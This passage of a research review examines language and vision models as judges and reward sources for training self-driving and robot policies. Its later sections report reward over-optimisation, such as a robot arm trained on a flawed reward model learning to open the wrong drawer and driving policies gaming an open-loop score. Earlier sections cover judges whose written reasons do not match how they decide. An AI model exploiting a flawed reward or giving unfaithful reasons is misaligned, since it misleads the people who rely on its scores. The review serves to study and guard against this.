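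Other road users don't all want the same thing either. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive and moderate drivers felt more comfortable following a human-driven car than an automated one. Defensive drivers felt safer around the automated car than the other two groups did, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and driving style had no significant overall effect on how safe drivers felt.

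None of the three systems was tested for its effect on other road users. In the *StyleDrive* benchmark, other traffic follows its recorded path, so a cyclist can't brake or swerve when the car cuts in. Wang and colleagues used a simulator where traffic can react, and ended each route at the first collision, but they measured only the car's own progress, comfort and success. When a parked vehicle blocks the lane, their car responds to "I'm in a hurry" by taking the earliest gap it classifies as usable, but they didn't record how hard the oncoming driver had to brake.

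## How far the model's judgements match people's

Whichever people a reward should represent, a language model's label helps only if it matches what those people would say. Suppose a passenger wanted the car to go round the parked van, but the model labels waiting as better. Three different errors can lead to that label:

- The model misperceives the scene. For example, it takes the van for the last vehicle in a queue at a traffic light, where waiting would be right.
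- The model misjudges which consideration matters. It recognises a parked van on an empty street but treats the centre line as decisive, which almost nobody would do there.
- The model substitutes its own standard for the person's. Its picture of the street is accurate, but it ranks caution above time, and this passenger doesn't.

Each error needs a different remedy. Better images or measurements can correct a misperception. A written guideline or examples of human verdicts can teach a model what matters in a scene, but they won't correct a substituted standard if they reflect somebody else's taste. That requires evidence about the person whose judgement the model is meant to match.

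### Random and systematic errors

Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose 90% of people prefer going round the van, and the model flips 18% of the labels at random. Going round then wins when a person prefers it and the label survives, or when a person prefers waiting and the label flips:

0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.756

The preference for Plan A shrinks from 90% to 75.6%, but Plan A is still preferred. In the Bradley–Terry model, its lead over Plan B falls from 2.2 to 1.1, so the reward model underestimates the strength of the preference by about half. An engineer can offset much of this with a smaller β. Weaker preferences need more data, because a 60% preference appears as 56.4%, and distinguishing that from an even split takes about 2.4 times as many labels as it would at 60%.

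Now suppose the model reverses every label for scenes with a parked vehicle, which make up 18% of the data, and labels the rest correctly. Its accuracy is still 82%. But in the van scene, the 90% preference appears as 10%, and the reward model scores Plan B higher by 2.2. More labels from the same model would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes, and a single accuracy figure can't show where. Ordinary traffic is also a poor test, because almost any standard favours the same plan on an empty road. A useful test needs scenes where standards conflict, with separate results for different kinds of scene.

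### Pairs on which rules and people disagree

Song and colleagues, from NVIDIA, the University of Michigan and Fudan University, built *DriveCritic* around such scenes. Its 5,730 pairs come from NAVSIM, and each contains the path a human drove and an alternative from a fixed set. In 3,289 pairs, one path strays from the centre of its lane but scores at least 0.2 higher on progress along the route than the other, which keeps to its lane. The human may have driven either one. The van scene would belong in this group. The paths in the other 2,441 pairs differ only in progress. The human drove the slower one, which scores 0.75 or less, and the alternative scores at least 0.2 higher.

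The paper's main author, who had over five years of research experience in the field, judged all the test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous. The table shows how often the author preferred the human-driven path.

| Type of pair | Test pairs | Human-driven path preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping against progress | 663 | 608 (91.7%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60.4%) |
| All | 1,166 | 912 (78.2%) |

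Song and colleagues then measured how often several judges agreed with the author.

| Judge | Agreement with the author |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, zero-shot | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3, zero-shot | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| *DriveCritic*, a trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.0% |

With 1,166 pairs, chance can move a result near 50% by about 3 points either way, so GPT-5 did only a little better than chance. EPDMS did worse than chance because the team looked for scenes where it goes wrong. In the 503 progress-only pairs, it always picks the faster path, which the author preferred in 199. Reversing every EPDMS choice would give about 59% agreement, more than GPT-5 achieved. These figures come from a deliberately hard set of scenes, so all of the judges would probably agree with people more often in ordinary traffic.

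### Recognising the human driver

A rule that always chose the human-driven path would score 78.2%, slightly more than the trained model's 76.0%. The model can still be useful, because the rule requires knowing which path is the human's, and the model isn't given that information.

The model could still work out which path the human drove. Along with the images, it receives both paths' scores for progress and lane keeping as text, and whenever both paths keep to their lane, the human drove the slower one. Recognising human driving would also have helped the model match its training labels, which mark the human's path as better in every pair where one path is better on lane keeping and the other on progress. Song and colleagues don't report how often the model chose the human's path, so we can't tell from the 76.0% whether it learned to judge if a plan is reasonable or only if it looks human.

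The log of a recorded drive already identifies the human's path, so an engineer could label pairs that include this path at least as accurately without a model. A model would save more work on pairs of a policy's own plans, where neither plan is the human's. *VL-DPO* has such pairs, but *DriveCritic* does not.

GPT-5's results with a written guideline are better evidence that a model can learn a person's standard. Given instructions distilled from the author's guideline, GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of the progress-only test pairs, compared with 60.4% for always choosing the slower path. The 82% may be slightly too high because the author refined the guideline while judging those same pairs. The paper also doesn't report GPT-5's score on these pairs without the guideline, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But a model that reaches 82% with instructions can evidently perceive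 most of these scenes well enough, which suggests that part of the zero-shot error comes from applying a different standard.

If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about 88% of the training labels match what the author would have chosen. The paper doesn't analyse GPT-5's mistakes, which may or may not follow a pattern. The mistakes in the lane-keeping pairs do follow one, because every wrong label there favours the human driver. The human driver made the worse choice in 55 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs in the test set. A model trained on these labels gets no examples of the human driver wrongly leaving the lane or wrongly staying in it.

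The test also can't distinguish errors caused by a substituted standard from other errors, because its labels reflect only one person's standard. Where the model and the author disagree, most other drivers might side with the model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between annotators. If a second expert agreed with the author on 80% of these pairs, a model at 76% would be close to the best that could be expected, but it would be far below that level if the second expert agreed on 97%.

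### Letting the model choose the rules

*DriveJudge*, which Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA published in June 2026, measures plans with code and uses its VLM only to decide which rules apply, so the VLM doesn't have to compare plans visually. The VLM receives four camera frames with the planned path drawn on them, along with top-down drawings of the road. It marks each of seven rules as "Useful" or "Questionable". The rules cover collisions, time to collision, drivable area, driving direction, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

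Going round the van ranks above waiting when lane keeping is switched off, but the model might also switch off progress. The prompt suggests that progress may not be a sensible measure when an obstacle suddenly appears, and a model could apply that to the van. The table shows all four combinations of lane keeping and progress switched on or off, with EPDMS weights for the remaining terms.

| Rules switched off | Go round | Wait |
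|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.906 |
| Lane keeping | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Progress | 0.818 | 1.000 |
| Lane keeping and progress | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The code measures both plans correctly in every row, which removes one source of error, and the model alone judges what matters. The model's two decisions can put either plan ahead or produce a tie.

The rules that multiply the score work slightly differently. When the model switches one off, the formula replaces it with 1:

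factor = g·s + (1 − g)

where s is the rule's score and g is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. *DriveJudge* can therefore restore the full score of a driver who moves slowly into the oncoming lane to pass something wider than a van, which the EPDMS filter can't do.

The same formula lets the model switch off the collision check. If it does, hitting the van would lower the score only through other rules. The prompt includes an instruction that collisions always matter. According to Sun and colleagues, all seven of the model's decisions match the training labels in close to 90% of validation scenes, but they don't report how often the mistakes involve the collision check. None of the seven rules covers traffic lights. A car that runs a red light, one of the paper's examples of unreasonable driving, would score 1.0 if it broke none of the seven rules, regardless of the model's output.

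### Sorting good driving from bad

To train and test the model, Sun and colleagues searched more than 300,000 driving clips for places where human driving scored badly under the rules. Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable in context and briefly explained why. This produced 33,577 labelled two-second windows, and the annotators considered 15.3% of them failures. The test set of 1,083 windows has a higher failure rate, 23.3%.

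The main result is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An uninformative score has an AUC of 50%. The table also shows accuracy when the team counted every window above a threshold as reasonable.

| Judge | AUC | Accuracy, threshold 0.7 | Accuracy, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything reasonable | 50.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
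| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 48.6% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1, zero-shot | 56.6% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% | 66.9% | 44.0% |
| Simple classifier trained on the verdicts | 58.4% | 77.0% | 33.5% |
| *DriveJudge* (8 billion parameters) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy of 76.7% is 11 points above Gemini's, but it is no better than calling every window reasonable, because 76.7% of the test windows are reasonable. GPT-5.4's scores didn't separate good driving from bad. Their AUC was 48.6%, and guessing would give 50%. With about 250 failures in the test, an AUC near 50% is uncertain by roughly 4 points either way, so GPT-5.4's result is no different from guessing, while Gemini's 56.6% is probably slightly better.

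*DriveJudge* matches people's judgements clearly better than EPDMS does, though EPDMS was at a disadvantage because the team chose windows with low rule scores. *DriveJudge*'s accuracy is about 7 points higher than that of calling every window reasonable. The improvement is easier to see in average precision on failures, which measures how many of the lowest-scoring windows are real failures. It was 26.3% for EPDMS and 59.0% for *DriveJudge*.

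The share of failures in a test also affects how often a flagged window is a real failure. If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of reasonable driving, 71% of the windows it flags in this test set would be real failures. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one window in a hundred is a failure, only 7% would be. A policy trained on those flags would mostly learn to avoid driving that people considered reasonable.

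Sun and colleagues also tested how much of the model's agreement with people comes from the rules and how much from training. The table gives the AUC for the smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of the model.

| Method | Zero-shot | After training on human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a score directly | 50.1% | 68.7% |
| Model chooses rules, code computes the score | 56.1% | 78.0% |

Computing the score in code added 6 to 9 points, and training added 19 to 22. The code corrects measurement errors, such as missing a lane violation in a left turn. Training could have improved the model's perception too, but the verdicts mainly contain information about what people accept. The larger gain from training therefore suggests that the untrained model's main problem was not knowing which rule violations people would excuse. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), driving models averaged 52.5% on a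 mixture of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about causes in traffic scenes, which suggests a related weakness.

Eight existing driving policies each scored about 0.06 to 0.07 higher under *DriveJudge* than under EPDMS, an older metric. Sun and colleagues conclude that the policies drive better than their EPDMS scores suggest. The same increase would appear if *DriveJudge* were too lenient, and the scores alone can't rule that out. Only two neighbouring policies swapped places in the ranking.

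### The missing 304 pairs

When choosing between two paths, *DriveJudge* picked the preferred one in 82.8% of *DriveCritic*'s test pairs, compared with 76.3% for *DriveCritic* itself and about 55% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 used zero-shot. Sun and colleagues say that GPT-4 produced the test labels and humans verified them, but according to *DriveCritic*'s own paper, the main author made them.

Most of this skill came from training on the same kind of pairs. After learning from the human verdicts on reasonable driving, the smaller version scored 58.8%. Reinforcement learning on *DriveCritic*'s training pairs then raised this to 80.6%. Learning what driving people find acceptable evidently did little to help the model predict which of two paths the author preferred. This makes sense for pairs like the van example, where both plans are acceptable.

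Before testing, Sun and colleagues removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs because they considered the preference ambiguous. Their example is a pair in which one path creeps forward and the other stays still. The paper doesn't break the removed pairs down by type, but its numbers fit a simple explanation. *DriveCritic*'s author had preferred the slower, human-driven path in exactly 304 of the progress-only pairs. If the filter removed those and nothing else, three things should follow:

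- 862 pairs remain, as the paper reports.
- The human-driven path is the preferred one in 608 of them, or 70.53%. A metric that picks the path closest to the human's will always pick the human's own, and the paper gives its accuracy as 70.53%.
- EPDMS, which got all 304 of those pairs wrong, rises from 41.4% to about 56.0%. The paper reports 56.5%.

This doesn't prove the explanation, and there may be good reasons for calling many such pairs ambiguous. But if it is right, the faster path is the correct answer in every remaining pair that differs only in progress. The 82.8% would then be weak evidence that *DriveJudge* can recognise when a driver should hold back. Anyone with the log would also score 93.6% on the filtered test just by choosing the faster path when both paths keep to their lane, and the human's path otherwise.

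The comparison with GPT-5 also needs some caution. GPT-5's 55.2% and the image classifier's 64.8% are the same figures that *DriveCritic* reports for all 1,166 pairs, so they may have been taken from that paper rather than from a new run on the shorter test.

### How current the zero-shot results are

The low zero-shot scores are consistent with the small gain of 0.96% that Xu and colleagues got from Gemini's choices in *VL-DPO*, and with the general VLMs' weak results on Chen and colleagues' trajectory-scoring benchmark. But these scores come from particular models and prompts, and all of those models are older than the current leading ones.

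The newest models differ a lot in tests of driving skill. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 control of a Toyota Corolla on a course of cones in a car park, with up to three attempts each. Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. The car could keep moving while a model was generating a response, so the test partly measured how quickly the models responded. Someone labelling recorded scenes can wait for an answer, and steering between cones involves no conflict between rules and preferences, so these results give little indication of how well the same models would judge the van scene.

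Somewhat newer models than GPT-5 have been tested in robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) asked models to score pairs of robot trajectories and checked whether the one that had made more progress got the higher score. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were right 71% to 72% of the time. RR-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, did best with 82.4%. Progress on a robot's task is easier to define than good driving, so models should find these judgements easier than *DriveCritic*'s.

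### The order of the options

A model's choice between two paths can change even when the paths themselves don't. Song and colleagues tested this by swapping which path their model received as A and which as B. Accuracy was almost the same before the swap (76.0%) and after it (76.5%), but the model chose the same path both times in only 81.8% of pairs.

When the verdict changes with the order, exactly one of the two answers is right. The model was therefore right in both orders for about 67% of pairs, wrong in both for about 15%, and dependent on the order for the other 18%. An engineer could ask for every label twice, once in each order, and keep only the consistent ones. On this test, that would raise accuracy from 76% to 82%, but it would require twice as many calls to the model and discard nearly a fifth of the pairs.

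*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the order of two options matters most when they are close in quality, so close pairs would be discarded more often than others. In driving, many of those will be pairs where both plans are safe and the choice is a matter of taste. Keeping only consistent labels could leave a dataset that teaches a policy to avoid collisions but contains little about how people like to be driven.

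Order effects can be much larger than in Song's trained model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested general VLMs on pairs of images that people had ranked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy differed by 30.2 percentage points depending on which image came first. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was only 49.9% in the reversed order. Giving it explicit criteria derived from examples of human preferences raised that figure to 79.8%, which suggests that the model could already detect the relevant differences but hadn't weighed them consistently.

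Shuffling the options makes this kind of systematic error mostly random, since neither plan benefits from its position on average. Shuffling matters more when a model picks from a long list. If the 12 drawings in a method like *VL-DPO* always appeared with the policy's most probable plans first, a judge that favoured early options would keep picking what the policy already does.

Wording has similar effects. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* found that rewording a robot's task could lead a model to give the same trajectory contradictory scores. Models with more stable scores also tended to rank pairs more accurately. An engineer can easily run the same check on driving labels by asking which plan is "more reasonable", then which one "a good driver would choose", and counting how often the answer changes.

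Only a fairly large test can show whether a better prompt has fixed such problems. In *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 58 of 80 pairs of robot videos, or 72.5%. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be between 63% and 82%. The weakest of the three judges agreed on 53 pairs, five fewer than GPT-5.5. A revised way of asking raised agreement across the judges to between 72.5% and 77.5%, but this was measured on the same 80 pairs, where a 5-point improvement is only four pairs. A judge that always chose the method people preferred more often would have agreed with them on 42 pairs.

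### Reasons written after the verdict

Many of these judges output explanations for their choices, and reading the explanation is sometimes enough to check a label. In one example from *DriveJudge*'s paper, *DriveCritic*'s explanation falsely stated that no vehicle blocked the road ahead and that both paths kept to their lane, even though the model had received the lane-keeping scores as text. Anyone who compared the explanation with the image could have rejected the label.

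A plausible explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may have produced it to fit a verdict it reached in some other way. *DriveCritic*'s training encouraged this. For 1,100 pairs, Song and colleagues told GPT-5 which path was better and asked for reasoning that led to that answer, then trained the smaller model to imitate that reasoning. This first stage of training raised accuracy from 48.0% to 64.5%, while reinforcement learning without it lowered accuracy to 46.4%, so the written reasoning helped training, but it may not describe how the model decides.

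In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model explain driving decisions, either from the scene alone or from the scene plus the path the human went on to drive. Human raters found severe hallucinations in 29% of the explanations based on the scene alone and in 50% of those that also used the path. One explanation attributed a turn to a mandatory-turn sign that didn't exist.

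Models also chose worse when they saw the options too early. Huang and colleagues asked models to find the path the human had driven among several similar ones. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 28.1% of the time when it saw the candidates from the start, and 56.6% when it had to commit to a decision based on the scene before seeing them, without any extra training. Another model improved from 34.0% to 65.6%. The correct answer is what one driver did, which isn't always what people would prefer. *VL-DPO*'s prompt already makes Gemini recommend a manoeuvre before it chooses a drawing, but hiding the 12 drawings until after the recommendation would be an easy change and might produce better labels.

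In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found a similar effect in models that judge written summaries. They showed five small open models two versions of the same summary, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as an older program's. The labels did not indicate quality. Correcting swapped labels changed the models' verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Asking the models to reason through a list of criteria made almost no difference. Making them first write down evidence with quotations, then judge from those notes alone, reduced the changes to between 5% and 22%.

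Some explanations favoured a false label even when the label didn't change the model's verdict. Among cases where the verdict was the same with and without the label, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards it, compared with at most 10% for three of the other models. These results cover only text and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But driving prompts can contain similar labels, such as which path a human drove or which path was the policy's first choice, and the model can build its explanation around them.

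Driving models show the same gap between reasons and actions. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave GPT-4o a false text description of the car's motion. GPT-4o correctly wrote that the car was in a lane and moving straight, but planned a path that followed the false description. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to an image can make the driving model Alpamayo-R1 steer into a collision while its stated reasons stay the same. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) edited the written reasoning of four driving models. In two of them, AutoVLA and ORION, the path depended more on the presence and form of the reasoning than on its content.

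The last of these studies also removed objects from the images to test whether a model's reasoning and its path changed together. The same method would work for a model that judges driving. If the model rates going round the van as better because the van blocks the lane, deleting the van from the image should reverse that rating. Adding an oncoming bus should also reverse it, but repainting the van should not change it. The test doesn't depend on trusting the model's explanation, and it needs no new human labels because the direction of each expected change is clear enough.

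## What happens when a vehicle is trained on the reward

A model that agrees with people on a fixed set of plans can still make a bad reward, because training changes which plans the model has to score. The argument has four premises:

1. A test set contains the plans that somebody collected, so its accuracy figure mostly reflects the common kinds.
2. The judge overrates some rare kind of plan, of which the test set contains few or no examples.
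3. The policy produces that kind of plan at least occasionally.
4. Training makes a plan more likely when it scores higher than the plans it competes with, whether or not it deserves the score.

If all four conditions hold, the policy produces the overrated plan more often, and the judge becomes less accurate on the policy's plans than it was on the test.

Suppose a judge is right about 95% of ordinary plans for dealing with the parked van, but overrates "squeezes", which pass the van with 20 centimetres to spare. Squeezes make up 1% of the starting policy's proposals. The judge gives them 2 points and people would give them 0, while both give ordinary plans about 1 point on average. The judge is right on 94% of a test set drawn from the starting policy. The table shows the best policy under the usual objective at several values of β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting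 policy.

| β | Squeezes | Judge's average score | People's average score | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1.01 | 0.99 | 94% |
| 1 | 3% | 1.03 | 0.97 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1.07 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 2.00 | 0.00 | under 1% |

An engineer who watches only the judge's average score sees steady improvement. The judge's error on squeezes would also have been easy to miss on the test set, because correcting it raises test accuracy by one point, the same as correcting a fifth of the judge's errors on ordinary plans.

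### The rise and fall of the true score

The standard measurements of this effect come from language models. Because asking people for new ratings throughout training is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, rose at first and later fell.

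When the policy simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score follows

d · (a − b·d)

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula is d · (a − b·log d). The team fitted the first formula to at most 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

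Keeping the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.6 for n = 12, the number of trajectories Gemini chose from in *VL-DPO*, and 10 for n = 60,000. A single choice among 12 is therefore weak optimisation, but a policy trained on such choices can diverge much further.

Random errors alone don't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the true score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, optimisation would always raise the true score, though more slowly than expected. If the two had equal variances, each point gained on the small model's score would raise the true score by half a point. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as overrating one kind of output, as the judge of the van plans does.

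Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth. All of these experiments used text, and none had people score the final outputs, so their constants don't transfer to driving.

### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

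Experiments in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show that a policy can keep getting better at its task while getting worse in other ways. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) would count such a policy as safe, because it defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher reward score means a lower true score.

Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight frames of video to estimate the probability that the robot followed its instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened a different drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came instead from the simulator's own record of the middle drawer, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer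 failures by only 1.6 points.

Robometer had looked reliable before training because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures were about one in six of all failures, so they barely lowered the overall figure. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

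Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Most of the robot's early attempts achieved almost nothing and scored low, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Wrong-drawer failures could increase even if Robometer didn't score them higher than successes.

Before training a robot on a second task, stacking a red cube, Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict that it would increasingly stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The wrong-cube rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The drawer result also held on a real robot arm, in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures were 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and 10.0% for the control.

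In driving, overtaking a queue at a red light looks much like going round a parked van. An engineer could collect the starting policy's plans behind stationary vehicles, ask people to mark the ones that overtake a queue, and compare the judge's average score for those plans with its average for all the plans they could replace. In the robot studies, this check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. All nine of its predictions were correct, and seven of them were made before training. But the check only covers failures that somebody has thought of.

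Other robot studies report cruder errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a zero-shot VLM labeled an unfinished task complete so often that the policy trained on its labels couldn't do the task. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scored a failed attempt to pull out a drawer 5 out of 5 and a successful one 2 out of 5.

### Higher scores and more collisions

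The clearest reversal in driving involves a reward computed by a written formula rather than a learned judge. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Toyota's North American research arm and the University of North Texas, adapted a published driving model to a new vehicle and city. The model first learned to imitate local human driving, then went through reinforcement learning with EPDMS as the reward, plus extra terms for stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

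| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for the driven path | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| As above, with a human range for speed changes | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The policy with the highest open-loop score had the lowest success rate. The car follows only about the first half-second of each plan before making a new one, and the team found that this first part was too fast. It exceeded the car's current speed by 0.64 m/s after imitation and by 0.70 m/s after training on the planned path. Such an error barely affects the reward. When the team sped up the start of recorded human trajectories by 1 m/s, the trajectories' scores changed by less than 0.001 on average. But the car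 makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds and repeats the error each time, so an extra 0.7 m/s per plan could add about 5 m/s in four seconds.

Zhu and colleagues kept the formula but used it to score the path that resulted from several plans in a row. They let the car follow the start of each plan, then updated its speed and position. The camera images still came from the recording, so a training rollout took 0.9 seconds instead of the 17 seconds needed to generate new video. The closed-loop test did generate new video, so it could help detect a policy that only works on recorded images.

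The test covered 90 four-second events, half of them scenes in which the published model had failed. The drop from 84.4% to 78.1% is about six events, averaged over three training runs. When the team repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, training on the planned path raised success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%, so the reversal doesn't always happen. A VLM that scores drawings of single plans could easily miss the same error, since an extra 1 m/s for half a second moves the rest of the path forward by only half a metre.

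Two studies found problems with learned rewards. Comfort under *DriveReward* was almost perfect in open-loop tests but fell in closed-loop driving. Ren and colleagues' planner succeeded less often when they trained it directly on their scorer than when it imitated targets the scorer had selected. They suggest that direct training moved the planner towards trajectories unlike those the scorer had learned from, which would be over-optimisation, but they didn't test this.

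### Checking the trained policy

Closed-loop simulation can reveal errors that build up from one plan to the next. Scenes rebuilt from takeover logs add situations where a real car got into trouble. If the surrounding traffic only replays a recording, neither shows how other drivers would respond to the vehicle.

A second score, kept out of training, can show that a policy has learned to exploit the first. Lu and colleagues trained on a modified rater feedback score and kept the standard one for evaluation. The standard score counts only the best match, so a policy trained on it can learn to imitate whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. Their training version averages over the rated trajectories, with weights that depend only on the human ratings. But both versions measure distance from the same rated paths, so a vehicle that squeezes past the van while staying within the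 permitted distance of a rated path could score well on both. A separate measurement of the gap to the van would be a better second score for catching that error.

The most direct check is to collect new human ratings of the trained policy's own plans, because these supply the scores that an engineer normally can't see. If squeezes make up 1% of the plans, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. Raters will see the squeezes first if they are instead given the 50 plans that the judge scored highest.

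A control policy helps to identify the cause of failures. In the drawer experiment, both policies had the same starting point and training method, so the reward must have caused the extra failures. *VL-DPO* lacked the equivalent control for a language model's driving labels, which is a policy trained on people's choices among the same candidates.

Training a vehicle on a reward takes more resources than measuring how well the reward agrees with human labels. Sun and colleagues say that testing a driving metric by using it as a reward is often costly and impractical, and they validated *DriveJudge* against human labels instead.

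### Takeovers on the road

A road trial can include reactions that no simulator models, and takeovers provide a simple measure. The best-known trial of a car personalised by a language model is Talk2Drive. Speech-recognition software transcribes what the driver says, and GPT-4 turns it into a command that changes how the car drives. A memory module retrieves the same person's earlier requests. *LLM4AD* (2024) reports that takeover rates fell by between 56.3% and 100% after the system was added, depending on the driving scenario. The takeover rate was between 0.14 and 0.29 without the memory module and 0.07 with it.

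If these figures are takeovers per trip, they are consistent with four, two and one takeovers in 14 trips. The real counts may be larger, but if they are that small, chance alone would produce a difference as big as the one between four and one about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues describe the trials as simplified intersection and parking scenarios with few other road users. People who have just told a car how to drive may also be more willing to let it keep driving.

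Talk2Drive also doesn't test a language model as a source of reward, because GPT-4 adjusts the car directly and no policy learns from its judgements. The trial is evidence that a language model can act on what a driver says, and that drivers may then intervene less. It can't show what happens when training steers a policy toward plans that a language model overrates.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) re-ran the Talk2Drive software with several language models, looking mainly at delays and whether the models' responses matched human values. It found safety-relevant failures even under ideal test conditions, but does not estimate how often they would occur on the road.

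In discussing policies trained on a reward, Ren and colleagues cite *World Engine*, which trained a policy on dangerous situations generated from fleet recordings and reports improvements in road tests. They group it with methods that rely mainly on simulated rewards or generated demonstrations, so it doesn't test a language model's labels.

A convincing trial would require a lot of driving. If a car needs one takeover per 100 kilometres and a new reward cuts that by a fifth, each version would have to drive about 35,000 kilometres to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. If the new reward halved the takeovers, about 4,600 kilometres each would be enough.

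### What the safeguards achieve

Engineers can put a firm safety rule inside the reward. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) does this in its second stage of training, where a plan that fails the collision or drivable-area check loses its entire planning reward. A policy therefore can't make up for a collision by earning reward for progress, but the rule applies only during training, so the trained car can still produce a plan that breaks it. A rule outside the reward can block such a plan while the car drives. In a related design, Talk2Drive keeps GPT-4 separate from the software that controls the car in real time. *LLM4AD* presents this separation as a guarantee of safety, but that is a claim about the design and would need its own test.

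Firm rules can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues tried cancelling the robot's reward whenever it moved an object the instruction hadn't named. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. A driving rule that cancelled the reward whenever the vehicle touched the centre line would have the same problem at the parked van.

Changing Robometer's input did work. After each attempt, the team put the unnamed objects back in their original positions, rendered the scene again and scored that version. In the stacking arrangement where the robot had come to use the wrong cube, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. This method needs a simulator that can move objects at will. A driving version might replace the queue with one parked van, score an overtaking plan again and check that the score changes.

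The drift penalty is widely used, including in driving systems such as *WorldRFT* (2025), but the evidence for it is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping the training early, since it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the true score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only delayed them.

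Zhu and colleagues tried a narrower alternative, comparing only the speed change at the start of each plan with the range seen in human driving. This restored the open-loop score from 0.763 to 0.785, but closed-loop success rose by less than one event in 90. Ren and colleagues limited where their scorer could replace targets. When they let it replace a target at any point in automated driving if another scored higher by any margin, the share replaced rose from 34% to 78%, and success fell from 81.39% to 79.36%.

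Combining several judges can help if they make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues cite work on language models by Coste and colleagues (2024), in which such ensembles support more cautious optimisation. In Luo and colleagues' own results, however, a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's would give 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.56 for all attempts, so training on the combined score should still make those failures more common.

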